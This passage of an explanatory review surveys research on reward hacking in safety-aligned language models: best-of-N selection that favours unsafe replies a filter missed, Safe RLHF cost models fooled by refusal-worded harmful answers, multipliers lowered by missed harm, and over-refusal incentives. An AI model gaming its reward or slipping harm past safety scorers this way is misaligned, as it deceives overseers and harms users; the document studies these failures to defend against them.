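The lower limit is the probability that at least one unsafe reply passes the filter with a score above t and no safe reply does, because the system must then return an unsafe one. The upper limit is one minus the probability of the opposite case, where at least one safe reply passes with a score above t and no unsafe reply does. Both limits hold for every t, so each can use the value that makes it tightest.

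Suppose that 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe reply. If t is the highest score a safe reply can get, then a(t) is 0 and b(t) is 0.01, so the lower limit is 1 − 0.99^N. That is 1% for one sample, about 10% for ten, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500.

A second theorem shows that this can happen even if unsafe replies don't outscore every possible safe reply. It applies when high scores become rarer more slowly among unsafe replies than among safe ones. More precisely, there must be a threshold t, which can rise with N, such that as N grows, the expected number of safe replies scoring above t, N·a(t), shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones, N·b(t), grows without limit. The probability of returning an unsafe reply then approaches 100%, even if unsafe replies score worse on average.

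Wachi and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation that used invented scores and no language model. Each simulated reply had a 39% chance of being safe and passing the filter, a 1% chance of being unsafe and passing, and a 60% chance of being correctly rejected. Safe replies that passed had a true value of 0.8, and unsafe ones that passed had a true value of 0.2. Each reply's helpfulness score was its true value plus a random error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe replies and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

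With one sample, 2.3% of the returned replies were unsafe, close to the 2.5% share of unsafe replies among those that pass the filter. With 8,192 samples, 99.96% were unsafe, and the average true value fell from about 0.79 to 0.20. A safe reply scores above 1.8 only if its error is more than five standard deviations above zero, while an unsafe reply needs an error only 1.6 standard deviations above zero. A batch of 8,192 samples therefore contains on average about 4.5 unsafe replies above that score, but only about 0.001 safe ones.

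When the researchers gave both groups errors of the same size, the rate of unsafe selections fell to zero by 32 samples. Extra sampling is harmful only if unsafe replies get the top scores.

### Why good average accuracy isn't enough

A scorer's average accuracy depends mostly on the replies that the model writes often, but best-of-N selection picks the reply with the highest score. Wachi and colleagues show how much this difference can matter with a model that can write only two replies, a safe one and an unsafe one. The model writes the unsafe reply with probability ε, and that reply passes the filter and scores slightly higher for helpfulness. The system returns the unsafe reply if it appears at least once among the N samples, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

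If ε is 0.01%, the filter judges 99.99% of samples correctly, and the helpfulness scorer's average error can be arbitrarily small. Yet picking the highest-rated of about 30,000 samples would have a 95% chance of returning the unsafe reply. A filter with a tenth as many misses would only raise the number of samples needed to about 300,000.

Few systems would draw 30,000 samples for one answer, so a very accurate filter still offers real protection. With 256 samples, the chance of selecting the unsafe reply is about 2.5%. But that is roughly 250 times the rate at which the model writes it, and the filter's average accuracy doesn't reflect this increase.

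Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a similar result for selection with one reward model and no filter. However small the reward model's average squared error on ordinary replies is, the loss in true quality can grow roughly with the square root of N, the number of replies sampled.

### The same filter with two different rankings

Wachi and colleagues also tested real language models, again without training any. They sampled 256 replies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests. The filter, Llama Guard 3, passed replies that it rated at least 95% likely to be safe. The Beaver reward model from Dai and colleagues ranked the replies that passed. To determine which of those were actually unsafe, they used the HarmBench classifier's labels as the reference.

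Among prompts that received a reply, the rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. The researchers then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and the rate fell to 6.8% with 256 samples.

An unsafe reply can be picked because no safe reply passed the filter, or because it outscored every safe reply that did. The table shows these cases separately. Because of rounding, some columns don't add up exactly.

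| Why the system returned an unsafe reply | One sample | 256 samples, Beaver | 256 samples, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe reply passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| It outscored the best safe reply | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

The extra samples nearly always included a safe reply that passed the filter, so a lack of safe options doesn't explain the rise with Beaver. Both reward models ranked the same candidate replies, with the same filter decisions and safety labels, so the difference between 13.4% and 6.8% comes entirely from the ranking. Beaver's ranking made the result worse than a single sample, while the other model's ranking made it better. A developer therefore can't judge the safety of such a system from the filter's error rate alone.

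The two reward models' training data may explain the difference. Beaver learned only from Dai and colleagues' separate judgements of helpfulness, while Skywork's model learned from a broad mix of preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that the model was 82.3% accurate on one benchmark's helpfulness comparisons and 82.8% accurate on its harmlessness comparisons. Skywork's model may therefore have given lower scores to some of the unsafe replies that the filter missed. Wachi and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the two models also differ in other ways.

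If the explanation is right, separating the scorers has a drawback, because the final ranking then ignores harm. Ranking partly by the filter's own score probably wouldn't help much, because every unsafe reply in the pool scored at least 95% on it. A second safety scorer that makes different mistakes would be more useful.

The effect was much smaller than in the simulation, and the classifier that labeled the replies may have counted some harmless ones as unsafe. When the researchers repeated the Beaver experiment with a different filter, ShieldGemma, the rate rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, a small increase given standard errors of about one percentage point on each figure. The cause was similar, though, since with 256 samples, 13.8 of the 14.8 points came from unsafe replies that outscored the best safe one.

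These rates exclude prompts that got no reply, and such prompts became rarer as the number of samples grew. With ShieldGemma, their share fell from 14.2% to 1.3%, so the number of unsafe replies per 100 harmful prompts rose from roughly 10 to 15.

### Best-of-N selection with a single score

Best-of-N selection can go wrong in a similar way without a filter. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use the term inference-time reward hacking for cases where stronger selection keeps raising the measured reward while the true reward falls. They compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The top-scoring reply out of many is likewise likely to be one the scorer overrated.

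Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the expected true reward changes direction at most once as N grows. So if more sampling helps at first and then hurts, there is a single best N. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it from a set of replies with both measured and true rewards. In practice, a stronger judge may have to supply the true rewards. Tuning N for safety could require labelling many replies, because unsafe replies that pass a good filter are rare.

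They also tested soft best-of-n, which picks each reply with probability proportional to exp(λ × score) instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In one experiment, they made the reward model wrong about only the top 5% of replies. With a well-chosen λ, soft selection achieved a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n once there were around 50 samples. All the experiments used a single reward and small Pythia models.

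In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found that accuracy on school mathematics problems peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. To counter this, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary replies. A large prediction error suggests that a reply is unusual, so they subtract a multiple of the error from its score. This raised accuracy at 512 samples to 81.1%. This penalty may help less with safety filters, because an unsafe reply that passes the filter may look ordinary.

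Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied a filter without a ranking. They sampled computer programs until one passed a set of unit tests, then checked the results with more thorough tests. For any given task, more attempts can't reduce the chance that a passing program is wrong. When they penalized wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. Even without a ranking, the wrong programs that passed the filter were enough to limit the value of more sampling.

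### Limiting how far selection can concentrate

Wachi and colleagues' remedy, constrained pessimistic sampling, makes the final choice partly random. The system first discards replies that fail the filter, then clips the remaining helpfulness scores to a fixed range of width R. Each reply gets a weight

w = max(0, (score − λ) / β)

where the system sets λ so that the weights average 1. It then picks a reply at random in proportion to these weights. A reply with a weight of 1 is as likely to win as it would be if every passing reply had an equal chance. No weight can exceed 1 + R/β, so a larger β keeps the choice closer to random. The method adapts one that Huang and colleagues developed for a single reward model.

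If κ is the share of passing replies that are unsafe, the probability of returning an unsafe one is at most

κ + √((R/β) × κ × (1 − κ))

This limit doesn't depend on N. In the simulation, κ was 2.5%, R was 4 and β was 1, so the formula gives about 34%. The cap on the weights gives a tighter limit, because no reply can get more than five times its random share, and five times 2.5% is 12.5%. The measured rate was lower still, between 1.5% and 2.4% for every number of samples tested. A smaller β weakens the protection, and with β at 0.02 the rate reached 15.2% for 8,192 samples.

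Constrained pessimistic sampling can't remove contamination, because it has no way to identify which of the passing replies are unsafe. Even a random choice among them would return an unsafe reply with probability κ. With Skywork and 256 samples, the method returned an unsafe reply 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for picking the top-scoring reply. Skywork's top-scoring replies were safer than the typical passing reply, and the added randomness lost some of that advantage. The method therefore does slightly worse than picking the top score when the ranking is good, but limits the damage when the ranking is bad.

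### A test with known safety violations

Robot simulations avoid the uncertainty of safety labels because the simulator records every violation. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled possible actions from a fixed robot policy. A second simulation predicted the outcome of each action and scored it separately for safety and task progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to these predictions.

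In one analysis, researchers discarded every action with a predicted violation and chose the remaining one with the best task score. When the predicted positions of objects contained errors, the number of decisions that led to an unexpected violation rose from 95 with five candidate actions to 161 with 75. Part of that rise may be because the lower count excludes 268 decisions where none of the first five candidates looked safe.

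Across all 60 tasks, they ranked actions by an equally weighted sum of the two scores. Increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 reduced the share of attempts with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1%, averaged over three types of prediction error. With perfect predictions, it fell to 4.5%. On average, the errors removed most of the safety benefit of extra candidates, but on some tasks extra candidates increased violations. On one task, violations rose from 40% of attempts with five candidates to 80% with 50.

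Making the choice partly random helped modestly. The researchers also tried refitting the weights on the two scores. This approach comes from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026), which combines several reward models using weights calibrated against true rewards. When the position predictions were noisy, the best-fitting weight on safety was zero, apparently because the predicted violations were too unreliable to improve the average true reward. Violations then rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

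### What carries over to training

The replies that best-of-N selects can also become training data. Lambert calls this rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and Meta relied on it for much of the Llama 2 project. If developers filter replies for safety and then rank them by helpfulness, any unsafe reply that passes the filter and ranks first becomes an example for the model to imitate. At the rates measured with Beaver, 13.4% of the selected examples for harmful prompts would be unsafe, compared with 9.1% if developers drew one sample per prompt and kept those that passed. Stroebl and colleagues similarly warn that reasoning models' training data may include wrong solutions that passed an imperfect check.

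Wachi and colleagues' theorem applies to the selection step if the samples are independent draws from a fixed model and the system filters them once. It doesn't cover what a model would learn from the selected replies. If fine-tuning made unsafe replies that pass the filter more common, the next round would start with more of them, and the problem could compound. But the researchers didn't train a policy, so this is only a possibility.

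PPO and GRPO fit the theorem's assumptions less closely because each update changes the model that writes the next replies. Lee and colleagues' training runs don't settle the question, because they gave no reward for helpfulness on harmful prompts. A closer test would train a policy on harmful prompts and reward helpfulness in every reply that passes a filter.

The limit on concentration carries over more easily. Wachi and colleagues prove a general version for any policy whose replies all pass the filter, however developers produced that policy. The limit depends on how far the policy has moved from the original distribution of passing replies, as measured by the chi-squared divergence. This divergence grows quickly when the policy concentrates on replies that used to be rare.

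The usual KL penalty is less effective than the chi-squared rule at keeping rare, high-scoring replies rare. With β at 0.1, a one-point lead in score can multiply a reply's relative probability by about 22,000 under the KL penalty, but it adds at most 10 to the reply's weight under the chi-squared rule. Huang and colleagues note that a KL penalty can fall short of the chi-squared guarantee no matter how strong the penalty is. A rare unsafe reply that passes the filter and scores well could therefore become common during training despite the KL penalty.

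## What happens to a learned harm score as the policy changes?

As training changes the policy's replies, an unchanged cost model can start to score more of them wrongly. These errors can do more harm in training with a safety constraint, because the measured cost also sets how heavily harmful replies are penalised.

### How Safe RLHF works

Much of the later work on safety constraints builds on Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF method. Annotators first labeled each reply safe or harmful. A reply counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as self-harm and privacy violation. Annotators then ranked replies to the same prompt separately by helpfulness and by harmlessness. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they had to give a single overall preference.

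The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary Bradley-Terry scorer. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together, by minimising this loss over pairs of replies:

loss = −log σ(c₁ − c₂) − log σ(l₁ × c₁) − log σ(l₂ × c₂)

Here c₁ is the cost of the more harmful reply and c₂ the cost of the other. Each l is +1 if annotators labelled that reply harmful and −1 if they labelled it safe. The ranking term shrinks as c₁ rises above c₂, and the label terms shrink as the costs of harmful replies rise above zero and those of safe replies fall below it. If two harmful replies have costs of 4 and 1, every term is small. If both costs fell by 5, to −1 and −4, the ranking term would stay the same, but the label terms would grow because both costs would be on the safe side of zero.

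With the safety labels, the first round's cost model ranked 74.5% of pairs correctly and classified 95.6% of replies correctly. A model trained without them still ranked 69.5% of pairs correctly, but it matched only 55.4% of the labels, and no threshold separated safe replies from harmful ones.

Training then looks for the policy with the highest average helpfulness whose average cost stays within a limit. At any moment the policy in effect earns

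(h − λ × c) / (1 + λ)

and the algorithm keeps adjusting the multiplier λ:

log λ_new = log λ_old + α × λ_old × (average cost − limit)

The number α sets how fast λ changes, and the average cost is a moving average of the cost model's recent scores. When λ is 1, helpfulness and cost count equally. Cost gets 80% of the weight if the average cost stays above the limit until λ reaches 4, and 20% if it stays below the limit until λ drops to 0.25.

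### Three rounds with fresh data

Dai and colleagues applied the method for three rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful replies to about half of their test prompts. In each round, they sampled replies from the latest policy, had annotators label them, trained a new helpfulness scorer and a new cost model, and trained the policy with PPO. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the current policy themselves (red-teaming) and added the prompts that had exposed weaknesses. After the first round, they tightened the limit on average cost from 0 to −3.

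By the end of training, the share of replies that human annotators labelled harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also rated the final policy 364 Elo points more helpful than Alpaca. The researchers also compared Safe RLHF's moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on the harm score. Very high and very low weights improved one aim at the expense of the other, and the two moderate weights still did worse than Safe RLHF.

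Fresh data only partly explains these figures, which come from 2023 and a weak starting model. Dai and colleagues warn that continued training with the same two scorers can easily lead to reward hacking. Within each round they therefore compared policies from different training steps, using human evaluation on a small test set and scorers trained on data from all three rounds. They kept a policy that had trained enough but had not yet over-optimised. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of new cost models from that of stopping at the right time.

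An old cost model may have to score replies that mix the wording of a refusal with harmful content. Asked about the ideal murder weapon, the first round's policy said it could not answer, discussed which weapons would suit the purpose, and then said again that it could not answer. The researchers call this partial harmfulness and see it as an intermediate state on the way to a policy that is both helpful and harmless. They don't report what cost the reply received, but the same combination fooled WildGuard. The third round's policy refused without suggesting any weapons.

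### New prompts and new replies

The replies a cost model scores can change because users ask new things. The first round's policy also wrote a program that judged government officials by race, because it was asked for code instead of an opinion. A cost model trained on plain questions and answers may not recognise harm in that form. Developers can look for such prompts before release, as Dai and colleagues did.

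Replies also change when the prompts stay the same, because optimisation makes whatever scores well more common. This happens in every training run. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured its effect, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labels, which would have been too expensive. This model's "gold" scores supplied the comparisons for training smaller reward models, and policies then trained against the smaller ones. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing.

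Gao and colleagues found that one formula fitted the gold score well in reinforcement learning:

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly they wear off. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.3, the gold score peaks at about 3.1 when d is 10.3, falls to 2.0 when d is 20, and returns to zero when d is 28. At that point, the policy is no better than the starting policy, although its measured reward is at its highest.

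Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their policies could train for longer before the decline. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 they were barely better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending training early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings.

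They attribute most of the decline to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

A cost model should have the same weakness, with its measured cost still falling after actual harm has stopped falling. But Gao and colleagues used a single preference score, and harm differs from general quality in that refusing reliably lowers both measured cost and actual harm. A policy trained only to lower its cost would probably end up refusing everything, as the Qwen team's guard-only policy nearly did. When the policy is also rewarded for helpfulness, training can favor hidden harm, because a harmful reply that the cost model misses can get a higher reward than a refusal.

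Scorers can also become less accurate because the differences between replies become subtler as the replies improve, which makes them harder to judge. Bai and colleagues' preference model was 74% accurate on replies from their basic models, 70% on replies from best-of-N selection, and 67% on replies from policies that they kept retraining on new comparisons. Unfamiliar replies don't explain the drop, because the preference model had trained on data of all three kinds.

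Safe RLHF's cost models show a similar pattern. Their accuracy at separating safe from harmful replies was 95.6% in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. The share of harmful replies in the annotated pairs also fell, from about 51% in the first round to about 11% in the third. If the third round's test set had the same mix, a cost model that called every reply safe would have been right about 89% of the time. It is therefore hard to judge from the 85.9% accuracy how many harmful replies the third cost model caught.

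### How missed harm can lower the multiplier

With a fixed weight on cost, a harmful reply that the cost model misses escapes its own penalty. With a moving multiplier, it may also reduce the penalty on other replies. Suppose a policy writes 100 replies under a limit of zero:

| Stage | Safe replies | Harmful replies, detected | Harmful replies, missed | Average cost | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
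| Early | 70 at −2 | 30 at +6 | None | +0.40 | Rises |
| Later | 70 at −2 | 15 at +6 | 15 at −1 | −0.65 | Falls |

The policy is as harmful as before, but the cost model now rates half of its harmful replies as safe because of their wording. The average cost drops below the limit, and the multiplier starts to fall. A detectably harmful reply might score 3 points higher than a refusal on helpfulness and 4 points higher on cost. It would earn more reward than the refusal only when the multiplier is below 0.75. Once the multiplier falls that far, training begins to favour harm that the cost model can detect.

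The extra detected harm raises the average cost again, so the multiplier stops falling and settles when the measured average reaches the limit. If the cost model missed nothing, these costs would allow 25 harmful replies in every 100. With 15 missed replies at −1, they would still allow 23 detected ones, for a total of 38 harmful replies. The constraint would still hold, because it limits only the measured cost, not the harm that the cost model misses.

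This argument rests on the update rule, and no published experiment seems to have isolated the effect. The closest results suggest that the effect isn't inevitable. Human-judged harm fell sharply over Safe RLHF's three rounds, although new cost models and human checks may have interrupted any such loop. Missed harm also fell when Lee and colleagues used Jev's probability as the reward, but their method had no multiplier, so the loop could not have formed. A direct test would keep one cost model fixed, record the multiplier, and have people label low-cost replies throughout training.

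Dai and colleagues designed the multiplier to fall once a policy is safe enough, so that training stops pursuing safety at the expense of helpfulness. A lower multiplier reduces over-refusal if the cost model is right, but lowering it is dangerous when the cost is low only because the cost model is wrong.

A fixed penalty avoids some of this. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) subtracts a constant multiple of max(0, average cost − limit), so the penalty weight can't shrink while the measured average is over the limit. But the penalty is zero once the average falls below the limit. This would happen in the later stage of the example, even though 15 of the 100 replies were visibly harmful and another 15 were harmful but missed.

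### Offsetting harm with refusals

A limit on the average harm score can allow harm even if every score is correct. If 90 refusals score −2 each and 10 harmful replies score +10 each, the average is −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero. The policy could give up to 16 harmful replies in every 100 and stay within the limit. If the refusals scored −5 instead, it could give 33, so making refusals even safer, which helps nobody, creates room for more harm.

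Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this safety compensation. (They are a different group from the developers of RECAP.) To demonstrate it, they started with a policy whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Training it with the average constraint did not make it safer. Their own method, RePO, reduced the number of unsafe replies.

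RePO replaces each reply's cost with max(0, cost), so a very safe reply can't offset a harmful one. In the example, the 90 refusals would count as 0 and the 10 harmful replies as +10 each, giving an average of +1, which violates the limit. The penalty weight rises whenever the policy produces costs above zero, up to a ceiling, and never falls. In practice, the algorithm scores replies with a cost of zero or less on helpfulness alone, and the rest on a weighted combination of helpfulness and cost.

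The researchers trained Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, using the public helpfulness scorer and cost model from Dai and colleagues.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Within the limit, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
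| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Compensation is clear in the Llama results, where the average cost after Safe RLHF was almost seven points below the limit but 23% of replies were over it. The Llama comparison is also fairer than the Alpaca one, because Peng and colleagues ran both methods on Llama themselves, but for Alpaca they used a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released. RePO improved safety without lowering measured helpfulness, which rose slightly for both models but fell for both under Safe RLHF.

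The last two columns differ a lot. RePO cut Alpaca's unsafe replies from 56% to 4% according to the cost model, and from 76% to 28% according to GPT-4. We would expect this difference if the policies had learned to satisfy this particular cost model, which also supplied the training signal. But the two models mostly scored different prompts, and GPT-4 already rated a much larger share of replies unsafe before training. The gap is therefore a poor measure of how far the cost model's accuracy fell. GPT-4 was not part of the reward, so its results are better evidence that RePO improved safety.

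RePO also brings back a problem from Llama 2's gate. If the cost model scores a harmful reply below zero, RePO treats the reply as safe and counts only its helpfulness. The penalty weight on detected harm no longer falls, which removes the feedback loop's main route, but missed harm still gets the full helpfulness reward. RePO's theorem states that its formula is equivalent to requiring a cost of zero or less for every reply. That requirement applies to the cost model's scores, so a harmful reply that the model misses still satisfies it.

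Another approach keeps a single summary of the costs but puts more weight on the worst ones. One such summary is the average of the worst 10% of costs, which is +10 in the example above, compared with −0.8 for the ordinary average. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs and includes several versions that emphasise the worst. The researchers tested the policies on harmful prompts from HarmBench, which they had not used to train the scorers or to choose between policies. GPT-4o mini compared pairs of replies and, more often than not, preferred those from the versions that emphasised high costs to those from Safe RLHF.

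That result is encouraging for new prompts, and it doesn't depend on the cost model's own scores. But emphasising the worst costs can only affect harm that the cost model detects. A harmful reply with a cost of −1 is far from the worst 10%, so it gets no extra emphasis.

### What a high-confidence guarantee covers

An average measured on a few hundred replies can be low by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this by dividing the prompts into two sets. They train the policy on one set under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which adds a margin to the average cost. The policy then answers the prompts in the other set, and a statistical test calculates an upper bound on its average cost:

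upper bound = average cost + t × (standard deviation / √n)

Here n is the number of test replies, and t depends on the confidence the developers want. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns no policy, and the developers may go back to the original model. The researchers trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that the method produced safe policies with high probability and improved helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods.

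The policy with 90 refusals and 10 harmful replies in every 100 would pass this test. Its costs have a standard deviation of 3.6, so with 1,000 test replies and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.19 and the upper bound is −0.61. The test would correctly show that the average cost is below zero, but this reveals little about individual replies, one in ten of which is harmful.

The guarantee also takes the cost model's scores as given. Testing on new prompts can reveal that a policy has overfit its training prompts, but the same cost model scores both sets of answers and can make the same mistakes on each. Chittepu and colleagues also train their cost model on rankings alone, without the safety labels. When Dai and colleagues tried this, the costs could not separate safe from harmful replies. A guarantee that the average cost stays below zero means little if zero doesn't separate safe replies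 from harmful ones, although developers could choose a stricter limit or add the labels back.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* uses a multiplier without training the policy. The method samples replies from a fixed model on a small set of prompts and searches for the multiplier λ at which the expected cost equals the limit. The search is easy because raising λ never raises the expected cost. The method then scores each new reply as h − λ × c and, in the version that worked best, returns the highest-scoring of several replies.

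The model stays fixed, as does the multiplier once calibrated, so missed harm can't keep lowering the multiplier as it might in training. It can still make the multiplier too low from the start, because calibration relies on the same cost model. Choosing the highest-scoring reply also favours replies whose cost the cost model underestimates, much as choosing among filtered replies favours unsafe ones the filter missed.

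The mathematics assumes fixed scorers and covers only the expected learned cost. The interpretation also holds only for methods that score complete replies. For methods that steer the model token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), the calibrated multiplier is a reasonable guess without that guarantee. According to the paper, calibration may also be sensitive to differences between the calibration prompts and the prompts users send.

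### Penalising uncertain or unusual replies

Developers could also guard against scores that are likely to be wrong by training several cost models and adding a multiple of the standard deviation of their scores to the average. If three models score a reply −2, −1 and +3, the average is 0, but adding one standard deviation raises the cost to about 2.6, so the reply counts as harmful. If they score it −1.1, −1.0 and −0.9, the cost rises only from −1.0 to −0.9. That small correction is appropriate if the reply is safe, but a harmful reply would still count as safe if all three models had learned the same mistake.

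*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) proposes reducing a reward when several value estimates disagree or when simulated human annotators disagree. The method's justification depends on an explicit assumption that the expected size of the reward's error is bounded by a function of these two disagreements. The method limits true error if this assumption holds, but the assumption fails when the estimates and annotators are confidently wrong in the same way. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests on simple grid worlds and simulated robots, which offer limited evidence about harmful text.

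Shrinking an uncertain reward towards zero is cautious, but shrinking an uncertain harm score of +3 towards zero would reduce the penalty on a possibly harmful reply. Uncertainty about harm therefore has to raise the score.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) look for unusual replies instead of disagreement. They train a reward model to compress each reply into internal features that keep information about human preferences and discard as much else as possible. They then measure how far a reply's features lie from those of replies written before reinforcement learning, using Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the features normally vary and how they vary together.

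Across four language models and 15 datasets, replies that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were clear outliers, while normal replies from the trained policies were not. The method therefore penalises large distances during training. It also tracks the share of replies that would be very unlikely under the original distribution, for instance with a probability below 1%. Developers can use a rise in that share as a signal to stop training before the policy gets worse.

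This is useful evidence from trained language models, but it concerns a single reward. The experiments don't show whether harmful replies that a cost model misses would look equally unusual. A harmful answer written in an ordinary, polite style might not. Miao and colleagues prove that their penalty amounts to a form of pessimistic training within the reward model's features, but the proof doesn't cover harm that those features fail to represent. The penalty could also discourage a thoughtful refusal that is unusual only because the original model never wrote one like it.

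### Retraining on new labels

New human labels can correct a cost model that has confidently rated a harmful reply safe, because they add information about harm that the model lacked. The other methods above take the model's scores as given or estimate when to distrust them. New labels are no guarantee either, because annotators make mistakes and the next policy will again produce new replies.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If developers divide the same total distance into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

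b × d × log k

With the earlier values and a distance of 10.3, three rounds raise the gold score from 3.1 to about 6.5. Gao and colleagues didn't test this calculation, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The drop in accuracy on better replies is a reason to doubt that b would stay constant. New data also doesn't remove the ordinary noise in a reward model, which partly determines a.

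Bai and colleagues have more direct evidence. They trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's comparisons all came from their basic models, while the second's were split evenly between basic models, best-of-N selection and retrained policies. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy, so newer replies helped even without a larger dataset, although this experiment covered only helpfulness. They also noticed that trained policies give less varied replies, which makes the new data less varied too. They partly countered this by collecting replies from several versions of the policy at once.

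More data of the same kind may bring surprisingly little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit on the improvement in true reward that comparisons can support:

improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of true reward among replies, K is the KL divergence the developers allow, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the scorer's errors.

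They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true scores and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as the scorers. The best improvement closely followed the square root of log M as they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. This 500-fold increase in data raises the square root of log M by only about 40%. They selected or reweighted sampled replies in these tests and did not train a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses KL divergence much less efficiently than selection, so developers can't simply apply K from this formula to PPO.

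The theorem assumes that developers choose which replies to compare without knowing anything about their quality. Red-teamers instead look for replies that are likely to be bad. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection for later work. Targeted labels may therefore do better than the theorem's limit suggests. For a cost model, the most valuable replies to label are those that score low on cost and high on helpfulness, because a missed harmful reply there would receive the most reward.

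Harmful replies that the cost model misses get harder to find as the policy improves. In the first round of Safe RLHF, both replies were harmful in 13,687 of about 31,300 labelled pairs, compared with only 1,973 of about 33,300 in the third round. If 2.45% of a policy's replies are harmful and the cost model misses a fifth of them, 1,000 randomly chosen replies will contain about five misses. Each round of labelling took about three weeks, including quality control, while a round of training took less than a day. The annotations for the project cost around $70,000.

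## Does rewarding safe partial answers remove the incentive to refuse?

In August 2025, OpenAI described safe-completion training, which rewards a policy for giving as much help as the safety rules allow. A bare refusal gets very little reward, but a refusal with alternatives can get much more, so the incentive to refuse weakens but doesn't disappear.

### How safe-completion training works

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about fireworks. The user asked for the electrical details of a circuit that sets off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, and OpenAI's o3 model answered in full. When the user asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording, o3 refused outright. OpenAI had trained o3 to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent, whereas safe-completion training is based on the content of the reply.

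In the first of two training stages, a reasoning model reads the relevant safety rules and writes example replies, and the policy learns to imitate the replies without seeing the rules. Harmless requests get a direct answer. Requests that are risky only in their details get general guidance, and requests with no safe answer get a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with two separate scores, both based on the final reply and not on the reasoning before it. The harmlessness score s falls from 1 towards 0 as violations of the rules get more serious. The helpfulness score h counts two kinds of help. Direct help means doing what the user asked, and indirect help means offering safe alternatives or a clear, well-reasoned refusal. A reply can get a high h for either. The reward is

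r = h × s

Here are three replies to the fireworks question, with invented scores:

| Reply | h | s | Product | Average of h and s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.775 |
| Detailed unsafe answer | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.475 |

Both the average and the product score the partial answer above the refusal, but the average still gives the refusal more than half a point for being safe. The product gives it almost nothing, because a perfect safety score only multiplies its low helpfulness score by one. The log-sigmoid sum works similarly. The separate credit for indirect help also matters, since ordinary reward models often rank partial answers below flat refusals even though users prefer the partial answers.

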